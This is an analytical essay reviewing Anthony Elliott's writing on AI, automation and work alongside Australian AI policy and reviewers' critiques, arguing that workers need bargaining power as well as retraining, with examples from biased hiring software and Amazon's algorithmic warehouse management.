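In the National AI Plan of December 2025, ministers promised to boost digital skills and widen access to training. Michael Keating, a former head of the prime minister's department, finds this inadequate in *Can AI fix Australia’s cost-of-living crisis?* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026). He thinks the section on training is mainly about developing AI, and wants the government to steer employers towards uses of AI that make workers more productive instead of replacing them.

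In his speech *AI in Australia's interests* on 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Albanese set out plans for a much more active role for government. He announced national standards for AI, which his government expects to put into law in early 2027. The standards would make large data centres pay for new power supplies, limit their water use, and give artists control over whether companies train AI on their work. On employment, he cited new government research showing high graduate employment and growth in software jobs. He said the employment minister was talking to employers, workers and unions, but he said almost nothing about retraining and offered no new income support for people who lose their jobs.

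Australia has become more interventionist, as Elliott asked, but mostly on electricity, water and copyright. According to Albanese, Ayres and Charlton in the accompanying press release, *AI in Australia's interests*, it has also created an Office of AI to coordinate policy and, recently, an AI Safety Institute. The Office of AI is part of the prime minister's department, so it is not the independently led body that Elliott and his six co-authors proposed.

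## Making Sense of AI and Algorithms of Anxiety on power over work

Elliott's 2019 proposals would have given workers new skills but little say in how their employers used those skills. He comes closer to addressing this problem in *Making Sense of AI*, where Chapter 5 covers automation and employment and Chapter 6 covers social inequality.

### More than skills

Elliott accepts that algorithms make firms more efficient, but he argues that more skills, retraining and education are not enough to empower people in an automated society. People also need "genuine capabilities, capacities and resources" to decide what place work has in their lives and to influence what happens (p. 116, a passage Brzeziński quotes).

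If five insurance clerks each work 40 hours a week and their employer buys software that saves 40 of their 200 combined hours, the employer can dismiss one clerk or keep all five for 32 hours a week at the same weekly pay. All five may be equally good at running the software, so training won't determine which happens. The outcome depends much more on whether the clerks can bargain together and could afford to leave.

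Meeting Elliott's demand would therefore require institutions as well as courses. A union or works council could negotiate over the software before the firm installs it. Decent unemployment benefits would let a clerk turn down a bad job, and a legal right to shorter hours would let her take some of the gain as free time. Elliott names none of these in the passage, and Brzeziński reports no other institution or policy from the chapter that would serve the same purpose. Elliott also wants people to develop these capacities "at the level of individuals", which is odd for a critic of new individualism. An employer can refuse one clerk who asks for a 32-hour week more easily than it can refuse all five.

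In an extract from the second chapter, Elliott gives a possible reason for leaving the remedies open. He argues that existing policies and political traditions have provided neither an understanding of AI nor an effective response to it. He says conservatism, liberalism and socialism are all tied to industrial society, and this may be why people often see the effects of AI in purely economic terms. But shorter hours and collective bargaining also come from industrial society, and he doesn't explain in the extract why they would fail when the machine is software.

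The same extract describes sceptics who regard talk of an AI revolution as a cover story for technology companies that hides the real causes of changes at work. This is an argument about power, because if a manager says that AI made lay-offs necessary, staff may not ask who decided to make them. Elliott objects that sceptics rarely develop their criticism systematically and mostly ignore how digital technology is changing manufacturing and the economy. He could still have used their point, since workers can only influence a decision if they know that somebody made it.

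Elliott's word "capabilities" recalls the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges how well people are doing by what they are actually able to do and be. IFOW, a British institute that studies the future of work, applies this approach to technology and skills. It cites research in which training was particularly successful when workers helped design it, partly because they could explain their own role and contribution. The insurance clerks probably know better than any course provider which forms the software misreads, so giving them a say might also improve the retraining.

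### Who gains and who loses

Elliott's argument about power and inequality is partly about data. As Gubenko describes it, the owners of data gain great power because they can analyse private information and use it to manipulate behaviour. Elliott asks whether data really belongs to the people who generate it or to the companies that store and process it. A delivery driver, for example, produces a record of every trip, but the company keeps the record and can use it to set the next driver's targets. In *The Culture of AI*, Elliott was mostly concerned with people whom technology puts out of work, whereas this driver loses out while still employed.

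The book also covers how biased algorithms reinforce existing inequalities, which the publisher's description calls "the automation of social inequalities". A company might train hiring software on the records of 100 successful sales managers, 90 of them men. Few of the 100 took years off to raise children, so the software gives lower scores to applicants with a gap in their CV. It rejects more women as a result, even though nobody programmed it to prefer men. The rejected women never get a chance to succeed in the job, so the next set of records looks much like the first.

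A prejudiced manager can do the same, but usually in one office, whereas a large company can run every application through the same software. HotTopics, a network for business executives, reports that Elliott returns to biased hiring algorithms in *Algorithms of Anxiety*.

Górska and Jemielniak found a related bias in AI image generators. Their study appears in a collection that Elliott also contributed to and that Burzlaff (2026) reviews in *The algorithmic condition and its limits*. They coded the person as white in 87 per cent of the pictures of professionals that showed an identifiable human, and the bias appeared even for professions in which most people are not white. The pictures themselves don't take away anyone's job, but the result makes it easier to believe that hiring software could also be wrong about who belongs in a profession.

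Neither Gubenko nor Brzeziński reports an estimate by Elliott of how much AI has widened inequality. Brzeziński says Elliott first examines the social consequences and then calls for a dialogue about new strategies. Such a dialogue would not help the rejected applicants much unless somebody could make the company reveal how its software scores them.

### From lost jobs to fear

In *Algorithms of Anxiety*, Elliott treats unemployment largely as one of many things people fear. He told the Blog of the APA that these also include deepfakes, information overload and autonomous drones.

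Fear can do harm even when the forecasts behind it are wrong. A clerk who expects software to replace her may not dare to ask for a pay rise, so her wages suffer even though her employer has no plans to buy any and she keeps her job. But an argument about fear is hard to test, because it would take surveys to find out how many workers are afraid and whether fear changes their behaviour. Elliott offers only a "provisional catalogue" of fears in the concluding chapter, which Smithies quotes.

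Elliott thinks people try to escape uncertainty by handing decisions to machines. He told the Blog of the APA that this can bring practical benefits but can also narrow people's interests. An algorithm uses their past choices to shape what they do next, so they have fewer and fewer chances to decide for themselves.

This describes somebody choosing a film on Netflix much better than it describes somebody at work. The viewer can ignore the recommendations, but when an employer in a warehouse hands a supervisor's decisions to a machine, the worker has to follow its instructions.

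Elliott also told the Blog of the APA that the book could be seen as an update of the French thinker Jacques Ellul, who argued that techniques come before goals, so that people increasingly do things because technology makes them possible. Employers who behaved like this would automate whatever they could, but Fleming's examples from Delhi and the London Underground suggest that cheap labour or a strong union can keep machines out. Fleming's view is more hopeful than Ellul's, at least for workers with enough power to influence what technology their employer uses.

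### Inside the Amazon warehouse

In an extract from the chapter "Automation after Amazon", Elliott notes that Amazon is the second-largest private employer in the United States. He objects mainly to how it treats its workers, which a count of lost jobs would not measure. He compares its warehouses with Henry Ford's factories, where managers measured and timed the work to speed it up, but sees a "massive difference" because Amazon has automated management itself and uses algorithms to watch its staff. The journalist Christopher Mims calls this system "Bezosism", after the company's founder, Jeff Bezos. Elliott argues that employees in such insecure work are "exploited and humiliated".

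Elliott relies mainly on Heike Geissler, who worked in Amazon's Leipzig warehouse and wrote about it in *Seasonal Associate* (2014). He thinks her account shows that the fully automated warehouse is a fantasy, because the system still depends on exhausting human labour, and workers come to feel like automatons. Geissler describes the job as a matter of "sheer endurance" and fears that employees are becoming placeholders for machines that have already been invented.

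A memoir like this can show very well what the work did to one person, but not how many others felt the same. Geissler's was also ten years old when Elliott's book came out. Elliott goes well beyond it when he suggests that the demands of these warehouses might be linked to rising antidepressant use and suicide rates. He gives no figures for this link in the extract, and both have many other causes.

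Delfanti's *Machinic dispossession and augmented despotism* examines the management system more directly, drawing on interviews with Amazon warehouse workers and managers. Barcodes let the company handle goods as information, which algorithms use to assign tasks and monitor workers. If a worker scans an item every 30 seconds, for example, the system gains 120 records an hour, so a three-minute pause is easy to spot. The algorithms also turn what workers do into data, which becomes part of the machinery.

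Delfanti calls the result a form of despotism that digital tools "augment". He thinks it would be futile to study the technical side of how the company organises work without also studying employers' authority over workers. The company could have a scanner tell a worker where to find a parcel without recording how long she took to get there. The interviews support Elliott's claim that automation can reduce workers' control over a job without eliminating the job. They can't establish on their own whether such a warehouse is worse than one with human supervisors, and some workers may well prefer a program to a bullying foreman.

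This is also the strongest support for Elliott's argument that skills are not enough. A warehouse worker who takes a course in data analysis still has to meet the same target. To change the target, she would need to see the data behind it, and she and her colleagues would need a way to challenge it without risking their jobs.

Elliott's own remedy is much less specific. He told the Blog of the APA that governments, big technology companies, users, consumers and citizens should work together to create "emotional literacy" in how society deals with smart machines. He didn't mention workers or unions. Emotional literacy might help people notice how often they let their phones decide for them, but it offers less to the warehouse worker, who already knows how the target makes her feel.

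### What the reviewers object to

Gubenko complains that much of *Making Sense of AI* paraphrases other people. This is fairly defensible, because the publisher recommends the book to readers with little or no knowledge of AI, and a survey for beginners has to report what others think. Gubenko also notes that Elliott says on the first page that he does not aim to present the current state of AI, and so regards Elliott's approach as a deliberate choice. This defence is weaker for the passage on empowerment, where Elliott makes a demand of his own and readers need to know how he would meet it.

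Gubenko also regrets that Elliott mentions education only briefly, without explaining why, and recommends a 2017 OECD report by Stuart Elliott on computers and the demand for skills, which is missing from the book's reading list. This brevity weakens Anthony Elliott's argument, even if he wants to show the limits of education, because readers can't judge how much else workers need until they know how much education can do for them.

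Smithies attributes the sense of powerlessness in *Algorithms of Anxiety* to its narrow focus on algorithms, which he thinks hides opportunities to use or change digital technology. He would like to hear more about activists who organise through digital media and about rural Chinese communities that resist mobile phones. He also cites the media scholar Wendy Chun, who argues that people who see algorithms as human designs have a better chance of improving and regulating them.

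In the Amazon chapter, at least, Elliott blames not only algorithms but also production quotas, unpaid sick leave and a lack of retirement income, all of which employers or governments could change. Not everyone finds the book so bleak. HotTopics says it is not a rant against AI, though it offers few frameworks for action. Even Smithies calls it "another wake-up call" and thinks Elliott's criticism may in some ways be the braver kind.

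However, Elliott shows the workers in the extract enduring their conditions but never getting a target lowered or winning a dispute, so Smithies is right that Elliott gives readers little idea of what could be done. Delfanti's account is also grim, but in it the workers' opponent is an employer they can bargain with, and an employer's rules are easier to change than a whole stage of modernity.

### Elliott's work since 2024

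Elliott appears to have made no public statement specifically about employment in 2025 or 2026. The only 2025 publication on his Adelaide University profile is a chapter on chatbots and the self.

Work had already become one topic among many in Elliott's lectures. According to the abstract in Keio University's *Social Science Since AI* (2021), he argued that AI was transforming everything from intimate relationships to "the changing nature of work, employment and unemployment". Robophilosophy's *Keynote by Anthony Elliott* reproduces the abstract of a 2024 lecture, which contains the same phrase but lists work first and relationships last.

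In autumn 2026 he held two fellowships in France. The one in Grenoble, in October and November, was on loneliness and how predictive AI affects intimacy. The other, at the Paris Institute for Advanced Study in September, was closer to the question of power at work. There he planned to argue that handing decisions to smart machines can erode people's agency but doesn't necessarily do so, a less fatalistic position than the one Smithies criticised. He also wanted to examine how automation is experienced by the people whose lives it directly changes. The project description doesn't mention warehouse workers, who would be obvious candidates, or any particular workplace.
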